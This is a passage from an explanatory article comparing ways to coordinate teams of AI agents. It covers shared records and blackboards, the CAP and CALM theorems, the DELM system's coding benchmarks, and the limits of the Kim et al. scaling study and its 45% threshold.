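| Three agents spread out over three landmarks | −6.7 | −6.1 | −4.9 |
| Four robots in a tiny warehouse, hard version | 19.0 | 20.5 | 31.0 |
| Four robots in a large warehouse, hard version | 0.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

A central team can always ignore its extra information, so if it scores lower than separate agents, its training failed to find a good joint policy. In the tiny warehouse, by contrast, even the best separate agents scored a third less than the central team.

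Many teams cannot use central execution. *ACPO* (2026) gives power grids as an example of a system for which it is generally unsuitable. Messages between agents offer a middle way between central and fully independent execution. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) notes that they give agents some of what their teammates see without relying on a central unit. But poorly learned messages can overload agents and make them perform worse.

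Agents that have learned to rely on messages also need a way to cope when messages fail. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains agents at randomly varying levels of communication and gives them a model that predicts teammates' missing observations. These agents received higher rewards throughout training than the baselines without such a model. Similarly, if a factory cell's neighbour last reported three waiting jobs and usually finishes one every ten minutes, the cell could assume ten minutes later that two are left. This estimate will be wrong if the neighbour's machine has failed in the meantime. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) mentions recent methods for networks whose reliability is unknown until the agents are running.

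### Agreements that only insiders know

Agents trained together can become consistent by no longer responding to what they see. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) had four agents repeatedly choose actions and predict one another's choices. Agents that could see what their two neighbours had just done scored 9.97, while agents that received no observations scored about 9. The agents had settled into fixed patterns that made everyone easy to predict, so they had little need for observations.

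When the researchers replaced two of the four with agents that followed fixed policies of their own, the score fell from 9.97 to 4.80. The surviving agents went on acting on an agreement that their new partners had never joined. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) describes such conventions as efficient but arbitrary, and cites earlier work in which tying them to observations made coordination more robust. (Here "convention" has its everyday meaning of a shared habit, whereas Jennings uses the word for a rule about reviewing commitments.)

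The weakness comes partly from the training conditions. Tessera and colleagues also trained agents from scratch with two partners that repeated fixed cycles from a random starting point. No prior agreement could help, and agents with memory learned to work out each partner's cycle by watching. *TANDEM* (2026) gives a related reason why agents fail after training. They learn with help from a critic that has global information, but they lack that help when they later face noisy observations or unfamiliar situations.

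For a factory, this suggests including breakdowns and replacement agents in training. Otherwise, a cell's agent may do well only while every other cell keeps its original software.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Language models can also form conventions by interacting, without further training. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). Two agents, drawn at random from a group, each choose one of two words at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five encounters, and the rules don't require the whole group to agree.

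With five remembered encounters and two words, there are only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups without running the model again. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B with eleven pairs of words, and the simulations agreed closely with real runs of the models.

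Nearly all the groups converged on one word, but often not the one the agents' initial preferences suggested. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an existing preference, or create one where the model had been neutral. For example, a single Llama agent with no memories prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to converge on "gay". This happens because a model's first choice is a poor guide to how it reacts to later experience. A model may pick two words equally often at first and still respond more strongly to partners who use one of them.

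The effect depends on the size of the group, and not in proportion to it. GPT-4o is neutral between "White" and "African" at the start, but the share of groups that converged on "African" was:

| Agents in the group | Share converging on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few early choices can lead everyone to either word. In a large group, random differences in those choices largely average out, so the model's systematic reactions to its memories determine the outcome. If each agent initially chooses at random, the share that picks a given word typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points with ten agents, but by only 1.6 with a thousand.

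Above a certain size, groups that reach agreement choose the same word every time. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A few large Llama groups did not reach agreement. In a test with ten agents, either word may therefore win, even when a thousand copies of the same model would always choose the same one.

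Different models can also settle on different conventions. When choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen groups and Phi groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups converged on "his", although the models' initial preferences were nearly identical. Flint and colleagues did not test mixed groups. Any two agents in a group could meet, and the choice had no context, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to working teams.

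The words in this game were equally good, so agreement on either earned full points. In a game like Son and colleagues', where one agreement scores 8 and others score 0, the group's choice of agreement would matter. A designer who knows the better option can write it into every agent's instructions and later check that the group still follows it.

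## Can a shared record replace a coordinator?

An agent that follows agreed rules still doesn't know what a teammate recently found. It can look this up in a shared record of findings, tasks and their status, which every agent can read and add to. If the record also lists the remaining work, agents can choose their own tasks from it, and the team may not need a coordinator.

### Blackboards

Early AI researchers called such a store a blackboard. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues described one in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980). Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly.

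Several independent programs worked on each recording. One proposed likely syllables from the sounds, another proposed words from the syllables, and others joined words into phrases. The programs never called one another. Each waited for a particular kind of entry to appear on the blackboard, then added its own guesses, so a new syllable could trigger the word program. The blackboard could hold both "till" and "tell" for the same stretch of sound until the rest of the sentence made one more likely.

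The programs always had more to do than the computer had time for. One program alone, which proposed words, generated about 50 candidates for each syllable, and each candidate created more work. A scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the one with the highest priority. The programs shared their knowledge without a coordinator, but the scheduler still decided centrally which of them acted next.

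Language-model agents can all run at once, so a team doesn't have to ration one computer's time, but it still has to avoid doing the same work twice. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* that recent blackboard systems for language models have kept a control agent, which picks which agent acts or which request goes on the board.

Agents can communicate through a shared store without knowing that they have teammates. Abrahamsson (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store that each agent's instructions described as its own scratch space. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation, and no agent's instructions mentioned the others. These two succeeded jointly only through the store. Abrahamsson recommends that builders treat any shared storage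 as a communication channel, keep agents' data separate within it and log its use.

### When part of the team is out of reach

Distributed computing has exact results on when machines that share data can act without waiting for one another. The best known is the CAP theorem, proposed by Eric Brewer in 2000 and named for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Consistency here means that every answer is correct, as if a single server had handled all the requests one at a time. Availability means that every request eventually gets an answer. A partition is a break in communication that splits a system into groups that can't reach each other. Gilbert and Lynch state in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that if messages between servers can get lost, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability, even for a single shared value that the servers read and write.

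Their proof also applies to the factory. Suppose the plant keeps two copies of its list of free spaces, and the cable between them fails. Cell 3 then requests the last free space in cell 4 from the nearer copy. However long that copy waits, it holds the same information whether or not a cell on the far side of the break has just taken the space. It can answer and risk sending two jobs to one space, or leave cell 3 without an answer.

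Gilbert and Lynch point out that a system that must always answer can give a wrong answer even when no link has failed, because a very slow message looks the same as one lost to a broken cable.

Different parts of a system can make different choices, though. The plant could always show its list of finished jobs, even if it might be a few minutes old, but refuse to give away a space until the two copies agree.

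### Findings and claims

The CAP theorem is about values that change, but much of what agents write in a record stays true. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two jobs for a group of connected machines.

The first job is to find deadlocks, in which one process waits for a second while the second waits for the first. Machine 1 may have a record only that process A is waiting for C, and machine 2 only that C is waiting for A. Once they exchange these records, either machine can report a deadlock, because no information on a third machine could change that conclusion.

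The second job is to free memory that no program uses any more. Machine 3 may hold an object that nothing seems to refer to, but a later message might reveal a reference from another machine. Machine 3 can safely delete the object only after it has received every message that could reveal such a reference, which requires coordinating with all the other machines.

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") generalises this difference. The theorem is that a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program P is monotonic if S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T), so more input can add conclusions but never remove them. Monotonic programs can also keep answering during a partition.

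In a team's shared record, the theorem separates entries that agents can write freely from those that need some form of agreement:

| Entry or conclusion | Could later news overturn it? |
|---|---|
| "Test 12 failed on this input at 2:05" | No |
| "Someone has found a fault in the parser" | No |
| "Nobody has found a fault in the parser" | Yes, if someone finds one |
| "Task 7 is mine" | Yes, if another agent claimed it first |
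| "All the work is done" | Yes, if someone adds a task |

Two agents can both see that one task is left and both claim it in the shared record. Each claim was reasonable when it was made, but the team can't accept both. The team could give the task to whichever agent has the lower number, but then agent 5 can't start until it knows that agents 1 to 4 haven't claimed the task. It is simpler to have one program receive all the claims and accept the first.

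*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to programs that may choose among several acceptable results. In one example, three voters each cast one ballot for candidate a or b. After two votes for a, anyone can announce the winner without waiting for the third ballot. After one vote each, it is safe to announce "no majority so far" but not to close the polls, because closing them rules out results that were still possible. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable choice a commitment, whereas Jennings uses the word for a pledge that an agent may drop. Awarding a task to one of two agents is a commitment in Hellerstein's sense. Only these commitments need coordination, and a designer can often put them all in one early stage so that later stages need no coordination.

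Designers can also rewrite a job so that more of it only adds information. For example, Hellerstein and Alvaro describe the usual way to handle deletions from an online shopping cart, which is to keep one growing list of additions and another of deletions. Copies of the cart can then receive the changes in any order and still agree. Checkout remains a problem because it could reach a copy before some of the changes do. One remedy is for the customer's browser to send a list of all the earlier changes with the checkout, so that each copy can wait for any it is missing. An agent in a team could do something similar by listing the record entries that its result depends on.

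Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies the theorem to an experiment by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried in which language-model agents planned trips. A single agent passed 7.5% of the tests, and a team with a shared notebook and an orchestrator passed 25%. The notebook cut errors from invented details by 18%, and the orchestrator cut errors in the areas it targeted by a further 13.5%. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook worked without elaborate coordination because agents only added to it. The theorem explains why the agents needed no locks, but not why the plans improved, since agents can agree on a record full of mistakes.

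### Splitting a shared limit

A budget is harder to share than a list of findings, because "there are five units left" stops being true as soon as someone uses one. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the example of an online shop's stock count. Checking it reliably before every sale takes coordination among several systems, so a shop may skip the check, occasionally sell an item that has run out, and send the customer an apology and a coupon. This works only if the damage is easy to repair, so it wouldn't suit a factory that risks overloading its power supply.

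Another solution is to divide the limit in advance. If ten agents share a cap of 100 units and each may use up to 10, together they cannot exceed the cap. Each agent has to check only its own use, so the cap holds even if every link between them fails.

Fixed allowances can leave units unused even when some agents need more. Suppose each of ten agents has an allowance of 10 units and needs either 4 or 14, with equal probability. Together they need 90 units on average but use only 70, because an agent that needs 14 gets only 10. On average, 30 units sit idle while agents go short by 20. If the agents drew on a common pool, they would use nearly 88 units on average, but somebody would have to approve every withdrawal.

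Agents can recover some of the loss by trading allowances. If an agent with 6 units to spare lowers its allowance by 6 before a teammate raises its allowance by 6, the total never exceeds 100. Only those two agents have to communicate. If the message between them gets lost, the team loses the use of 6 units but stays within the cap.

Agents may still overspend their own allowances. Heng's agents kept to their shared limit only when software enforced it, so software would probably have to enforce each allowance too.

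### A team with no main agent

Mao and colleagues built DELM, a system in which two or four coding agents work from a shared record and a task queue. It runs on top of existing coding tools, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent has its own workspace and has to hand in a complete solution. They work as follows:

1. The first agent to start inspects the job, reserves one part for itself and puts other parts in the queue. If it stops before doing this, the next agent takes over.
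2. Agents claim parts from the queue. The first claim wins, and an agent that loses learns who has the part. Nobody may hold more than one unfinished claim, but anyone can add tasks at any time.
3. When an agent has a usable result, even a partial one, it adds a short entry to the record. A FACT entry gives a finding that observations support, and a FAIL entry gives an approach or hypothesis that they contradicted. Both state their scope and evidence. Entries can include files for others to copy.
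4. Agents read the record when they start a new part of the problem and again before they hand in their work. They see only what is new since they last looked.
5. Nobody edits an entry. An agent that finds a defect in a shared result adds a FAIL entry that describes when it occurs, and the fix follows as another entry.
6. Each agent checks its solution against the original task, deals with any FAIL entry that affects it, and hands the solution in.

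In this design, the queue handles the choices that can't be undone, and the record only grows. A program still decides who gets each task, but it only checks which claim came first, so it takes far less time than a main agent that reads reports and plans. The first agent also acts as a planner, but only briefly.

An agent that stops without finishing its task doesn't hold up the rest. The others can build the missing part themselves, starting from whatever that agent had shared. They wait only if they have nothing else useful to do, and they check the record again after at most 25 seconds.

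Exclusive claims can't prevent all repeated work, because two tasks with different titles may overlap. In one run, two of the four agents designing an optical device began adjusting the same five measurements. One read the other's entry, stopped its own search and went back to a different part of the design.

Handing in a solution is a weak point because an agent may do so while a teammate is still testing, and a later entry in the record can overturn the conclusion that no relevant failure is open. DELM accepts this risk to save time.

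### Speed and accuracy

Mao and colleagues tested DELM on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents do technical work through the command line. They ran each arrangement three times. The lead agents in the table created subagents with the tools' built-in feature.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | | | |
| One agent (Codex) | 71.7% | 26.9 | $9.01 |
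| Lead agent with subagents | 71.7% | 20.0 | $25.80 |
| DELM, two agents | 85.0% | 17.5 | $13.65 |
| DELM, four agents | 81.7% | 13.2 | $23.90 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | | | |
| One agent (Claude Code) | 81.7% | 130.8 | $20.31 |
| Lead agent with subagents | 80.0% | 138.6 | $30.88 |
| DELM, two agents | 93.3% | 64.8 | $17.91 |
| DELM, four agents | 89.2% | 52.5 | $29.98 |

The gain in accuracy is clearer with Claude Opus 5.5 than with GPT-6 Astra, whose scores varied by 12 or 13 points from run to run, about as much as the gain. The speedup with GPT-6 Astra may also be slightly overstated. Mao and colleagues chose tasks on which Codex had taken between 15 minutes and an hour, and they seem to have used the same Codex runs as the baseline. If so, any task on which Codex was slow only by chance would count in DELM's favour. This bias doesn't affect the comparison with Claude Code, where the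 speedup was larger.

Mao and colleagues say other systems are slow because their agents spend time waiting or repeating work. They traced one task in detail, in which agents built the processor, graphics and audio of a retro games console. With Claude Code's subagents, the main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for the work it had delegated, and waiting took up 44% of all the agents' time. A DELM team of four spent 2% of its time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster. On the same task with GPT-6 Astra, one agent took 27 minutes, two took 21 and four took 7.5.

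The console divides neatly into components, so it suits a team unusually well. Waiting also does no harm if the main agent has nothing useful to do. Mao and colleagues don't give average waiting times for the other tasks.

Passing reports through a main agent can also lose information. In one coding task, a subagent found that combining several search filters into one would give wrong results for some kinds of data. The main agent restated this warning as a trade-off that was acceptable in many cases, and the run failed. A DELM agent that found the same problem recorded it as a FAIL entry. A teammate then wrote a solution that combined the filters only where it was safe.

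DELM also did well on the other coding tests. DeepSWE and SWE-bench Verified consist of software engineering tasks. Mao and colleagues again picked ten long tasks from DeepSWE. In ProgramBench, agents have two hours to rebuild a program from its manual and a working copy whose code they can't read. The table shows the share of tasks solved or, for ProgramBench, the share of hidden tests passed.

| Test | Model | Best other system | DELM, two agents | DELM, four agents |
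|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | GPT-6 Astra | 90.0% | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSWE | Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.3% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 63.7% | 66.1% |
| ProgramBench (ctags) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.3% | 41.1% | 53.3% |
| ProgramBench (pandoc) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.1% | 38.3% | 50.0% |

On ProgramBench, the only baseline was a single Claude Code agent. The four DELM agents had four times its working time and passed about 1.6 times as many tests.

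Claude Code scored 50% on DeepSWE with subagents and 72% without them. Many of the runs with subagents failed because the main agent held back the final version while it waited for its subagents, and Claude Code by default shuts down after ten minutes of such waiting. A different setting might have prevented some of those failures, so we can't attribute the whole gap between Claude Code with subagents and DELM to central coordination.

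### Where the gains came from

Mao and colleagues also removed one feature of DELM at a time and repeated the Terminal-Bench tasks with two agents. The table gives each version's speed relative to a single agent.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Agents share results only when a task is finished | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Agents can't see who is doing what | 0.87 | 0.82 |
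| Direct messages instead of the shared record | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Any one of these changes removed nearly all the benefit of the second agent. Hiding who was doing what did the most damage. The agents still had a record of findings, but they took on overlapping work and noticed only after both had spent time on it.

Accuracy depended little on any one of these features. Removing one lowered it by at most 3.0 points with GPT-6 Astra and 3.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. The full system had beaten a single agent by 13.3 and 11.7 points, so even the largest drop left about three quarters of that gain.

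Some of it may come from DELM's instructions, which run to several pages and include general advice, such as how to check a solution against the original task and how to plan for speed requirements. The agents in the other systems got the task and, at most, one sentence asking them to use subagents. Mao and colleagues didn't test a single agent with DELM's advice, so they can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of teamwork.

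### Limits of the record

On Terminal-Bench, four DELM agents were faster than two but 3 to 4 points less accurate. Mao and colleagues explain that each agent in a larger team builds less of its own solution and takes more components from others. These components may not fit together well, and a defect in one can end up in all four solutions. DELM agents copied shared files 5,237 times over 720 agent sessions, and in 80% of the sessions an agent later copied a revised version of something it had already taken. Corrections can also spread through this copying, but only to agents that haven't finished.

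Written notes also work poorly for exact counting. On OOLONG, a test of classifying and counting many entries, DELM scored 53.3%, compared with 56.0% for a method in which a model writes programs to count. Combining the two methods raised the score to 64.0%.

The amount a team has to read grows quickly with its size. On Terminal-Bench, the record held about 3,500 tokens per agent at the end of a task, and every agent reads nearly all of it. Two agents therefore read about 7,000 tokens each, or 14,000 in total. If twenty agents each wrote as much, the record would reach 70,000 tokens and the team would read 1.4 million. In DELM's runs with GPT-6 Astra, reading the record accounted for 9% of the cost of a Terminal-Bench task with two agents and 18% with four. Agents in a larger team would have to read selectively, and could then miss an entry they needed.

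### Why Cursor's shared file failed

Cursor's twenty agents with equal status also worked from a shared file, but they got only as much done as two or three agents would. Several differences could explain why DELM did better.

Team size is one factor. The lock that slowed Cursor's twenty agents would barely have slowed two, so its shared file might have worked for a team that small. DELM might not work for twenty agents.

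The models also differed. Cursor's system used models such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. But DELM also improved results with Gemini 3 Flash, which came out in December 2025, around the time of Cursor's experiments, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the tasks for Gemini 3 Flash took only a minute or two.

The form of the record probably mattered too. Cursor's agents changed entries in a single file, so any two updates could conflict. They also had to take and release the lock themselves. Lin reports that the agents didn't understand what holding it meant, and that more instructions didn't help. A DELM agent makes a claim with a single command, and the software does the rest.

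A shared record can also work with less polished software. Anthropic had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. To claim a task, an agent added a small file named after it to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git made the second choose another. InfoQ (2026) reports that the project had no orchestrating agent. The agents managed these locks themselves, as Cursor's did, but each lock covered only one task, so a forgotten one could not stop the whole team.

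Locks can't be the full explanation, because Cursor's agents still avoided hard tasks after the locks were gone. The rules for dividing the work may have been decisive. Cursor deliberately told its agents as little as possible about how to organise themselves, and an agent could finish a small, safe change and move on. Every DELM agent had to hand in a complete solution, so it still had to deal with any hard part that nobody claimed. DELM's jobs were also well defined and took at most a few hours, whereas Cursor's agents were building a web browser.

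A visible list of tasks and owners wasn't enough for the self-organising teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested, because the agents all claimed tasks at the same time. DELM's agents act at different times and learn immediately whether a claim has succeeded. Neither system checks whether tasks marked as done are actually finished, but each DELM agent has to test its own final solution.

Mao and colleagues' experiments support only some of these explanations. They show that two agents work faster if they can see each other's status and partial results. They don't include a version without exclusive claims or one in which agents submit a single joint solution, and no team had more than four agents. Cursor didn't report trying its shared file with a smaller team or with a separate lock for each task.

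## Can the balance be matched to the task?

A design that suits one task can fail on another. In tests by Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, a fixed plan worked better than a leader only when the team already knew what the work was. Designers would therefore like to choose a design based on features of the task, or let the team change the design as it works.

### Five arrangements on the same tasks

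*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. The agents in an *independent* team never communicate, and the system simply joins their outputs. A *decentralised* team debates in rounds until it agrees. A *centralised* team has an orchestrator that hands out work and checks the results, and a *hybrid* team adds some direct messages between the workers.

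The researchers tested these arrangements with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total budget, which averaged about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task, so the agents in a team had to divide that budget among themselves. The table shows how teams' average scores on four of the task sets differed from a single agent's.

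| Task set | One agent's score | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

The changes are percentages of the single agent's score, not percentage points. On financial analysis, the centralised teams got 28 more tasks right per hundred. On web research, the decentralised teams' 9.2% gain is only about three more per hundred. Hybrid teams did slightly worse than decentralised ones on financial analysis and lost 39.1% on planning, the smallest loss of any team.

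The other two task sets were fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). On SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse than one agent. On Terminal-Bench, independent teams did 2% better than one agent and centralised teams did 19% worse. Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks from each set, so a typical score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

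### What the traces show

Records of individual runs explain much of the contrast between planning and financial analysis. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks in the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team split this job among three agents, but only one did anything the task required. Of the other two, one researched the recipe, which any agent could look up instantly, and one checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

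In financial analysis, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, then one source after another, and used up its turns without researching broadly enough. The workers in a centralised team could follow different lines of research at the same time and find information the others had not seen.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' messages reduced their uncertainty, in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. In financial analysis, the average was 1.4 bits in successful runs and 0.4 in failed ones. This measure correlated with the teams' advantage in financial analysis (0.71) but not significantly in planning (0.18), where the agents see the same inventory and so have little to tell one another.

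When the token budget is fixed, messages between agents also leave fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, and a centralised team took 27.7. Spread evenly, 4,800 tokens come to 667 per turn for the single agent and 173 for the team. Shorter turns may be worthwhile if the extra turns bring in new facts. In planning, each step depends on the one before, so the team had less room to reason in each turn and gained nothing from the extra turns.

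Checking one another's work brought some benefit too. The table shows how often different errors occurred.

| Error | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numerical errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Ignoring something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
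| Misread messages, clashes over tasks, outdated information | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The last row shows coordination noise, which reached 12.4% in hybrid teams, where agents had to reconcile an orchestrator's instructions with messages from their peers. Decentralised teams caught mistakes nearly as well as centralised ones but produced slightly more coordination noise.

### Misreadings of the error and overhead figures

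The paper's summary states that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. These agents never communicate, so the figure doesn't describe decentralised coordination. Decentralised teams amplify errors 7.8 times, compared with 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams.

In the longer version of the paper, Kim and colleagues explain that the 17-fold figure estimates the extra work that errors cause, based on the tokens in each run's record. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks on average and single agents 53%, a ratio of less than 1.2. For centralised and decentralised teams, the ratio to single agents is almost exactly 1.

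The error figure also did not predict performance by itself once the researchers controlled for other factors (p = 0.658). It did interact with the single agent's score, in that arrangements with a high error figure do worse where one agent already does well (p = 0.030). But the researchers used the same error figure for an arrangement across all six task sets. The regression therefore had only five distinct error figures, and can hardly separate their effect from the other differences between the arrangements.

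Decentralised teams had slightly less overhead than centralised ones (263% against 285%), and hybrid teams had far more, at 515%. The paper sometimes describes these figures as extra tokens, but they match the counts of turns exactly. For example, centralised teams took 27.7 turns, which is 285% more than a single agent's 7.2. Centralised and decentralised teams both achieved about a third as many successes per token as a single agent.

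The teams in the main experiment had at most four agents, too few to show much of the steep growth in messages between equals. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams running the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams running Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

### How the estimates changed

The first version of the paper covered 180 configurations and four task sets. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and measures of coordination such as overhead. The formula also includes products of these quantities to test, for example, whether overhead does more harm when there are many tools. Adding the two software task sets weakened most of the results.

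| Term in the formula | 180 configurations | 260 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent's score × number of agents | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Overhead × number of tools | −0.141 | −0.033 (not significant) |
| Error figure × number of tools | −0.097 | +0.022 (not significant) |
| Share of variation predicted in held-out data | 51% | 37% |

The early version also reported that the formula carried over to kinds of task it had not been fitted to. The longer version acknowledges that predicting scores on a new kind of task is difficult. Its remaining claim is about choosing between arrangements on familiar kinds of task. For held-out configurations of these tasks, the formula identified the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for picking at random.

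Six task sets are also very few for learning how task features matter. There are 260 configurations, but all those on the same task set have the same number of tools. After accounting for this, the researchers no longer treat the effects involving tools as firm findings and now describe them as patterns in a consistent direction.

### The 45 per cent rule

The paper's best-known practical advice is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It comes from two terms in the formula. Leaving aside a small term for repeated work, the part that depends directly on the number of agents, n, is

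(β₄ + β₁₇P) × log(1 + n),

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. More agents help as long as the bracket is positive. With β₄ = 0.040 and β₁₇ = −0.236, the bracket reaches zero at P = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

That break-even point is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for β₄ runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with β₁₇ held fixed, the break-even point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The evidence for the β₁₇ term, which expresses the rule most directly, is also only suggestive after the stricter statistical checks. The term for the single agent's score alone clearly passes them, and its coefficient is positive, which means teams tend to do well on the same tasks that one agent does well on.

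In one test, the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of a model with one of the two software task sets. But it failed on office tasks, where decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. A single-agent score below the threshold doesn't guarantee that a team will help, either. On web research, where a single agent scored 32%, centralised teams did no better and independent teams scored a third lower.

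The rule is also hard to separate from the structure of the tasks. Planning in Minecraft had a high single-agent score and steps that must be done in order, while financial analysis had a low score and work that divides easily. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, because a team can raise a score of 35% by at most 186% in relative terms, but a score of 80% by at most 25%.

The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Later results support that caution, since two DELM agents outperformed single agents that already succeeded more than 70% of the time.

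Different budgets may explain this disagreement. Mao and colleagues did not hold DELM to one agent's budget, although its two agents did not always cost more than one. Their tasks were also far larger, so each agent in a team still had plenty of room to work, unlike an agent with a share of 4,800 tokens. Kim and colleagues' newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and stronger models may also waste less on coordination.

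### Teams that design themselves

If the right arrangement depends on the task, software could try to choose it. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that do this in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. Some assemble a team for each question, while others search for a good design beforehand and reuse it. All six are centralised.

Automatically designed teams were compared with a single agent that answers the same question five times and takes a majority vote. With GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the single agent usually matched or beat the teams on science questions, software repair and web research, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The teams had a clear advantage only on very hard mathematics with the two strongest models. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* likewise reports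 that the apparent advantage of teams comes largely from extra computing, with important exceptions.

Voting on five separate answers removes some of the wrong ones. If each answer is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of the five is right 68% of the time. The independent team that did so badly in Kim and colleagues' study also worked separately, but it had no vote, so wrong answers went straight into the joint result.

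The task sets may have given teams no chance to show their strengths, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built one that should suit a team. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for many companies and the trades of several investors. The system has to work out when each investor could have reached a profit or loss target, and then which investor got there first or last. The investors can be handled separately, and most of the price table is irrelevant to any one of them.

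The automatically designed teams still gained little. With GPT-5, the best of them scored six points above the voting agent's 57.0%, at nearly twice the cost. A team the researchers designed by hand scored 96.5% for about the same cost as the voting agent. In this team, one agent reads the problem and sets out its structure. An ordinary program then starts two agents for each investor, one to find the relevant prices and one to do the calculations, and compares the results.

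Here, as in the coding teams with pre-assigned work, the coordinator is a program with the exact division of the task built in. The designers had built the task themselves, so they knew things about it that a team facing an unfamiliar job would not. Part of the gain may also come from letting a program make the final comparison. The hand-designed team also needed capable workers. The same design raised GPT-OSS-120B only from 26.1% to 36.1% and did not help GPT-4o, because that model kept making mistakes in retrieval and arithmetic.

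### Settings between the extremes

Most comparisons are between complete designs. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single system with a parameter, d, that ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much the agents decide for themselves. At d = 0, a centralised team handles the whole task, and its controller plans, picks workers and reviews their results. At d = 1, a decentralised team handles the whole task, and each agent chooses whether to do the work, split it or pass it on.

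Between the ends, a coordinator first divides the task and then draws lots for each piece. The chance that a piece goes to the decentralised team is

q = 2d for 0 < d ≤ 0.5, with the task cut into small pieces, and
q = 2d − 1 for 0.5 < d < 1, with the task cut into larger pieces.

At d = 0.25 the pieces are small, and at d = 0.75 they are larger. In both cases the decentralised team handles half of them. Larger pieces leave more for the receiving agents to decide. The researchers tested fifteen values of d with five agents, all running Qwen3-Next-80B. The agents kept a memory of earlier tasks, which came from the BBH reasoning puzzles or, in one case, from the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

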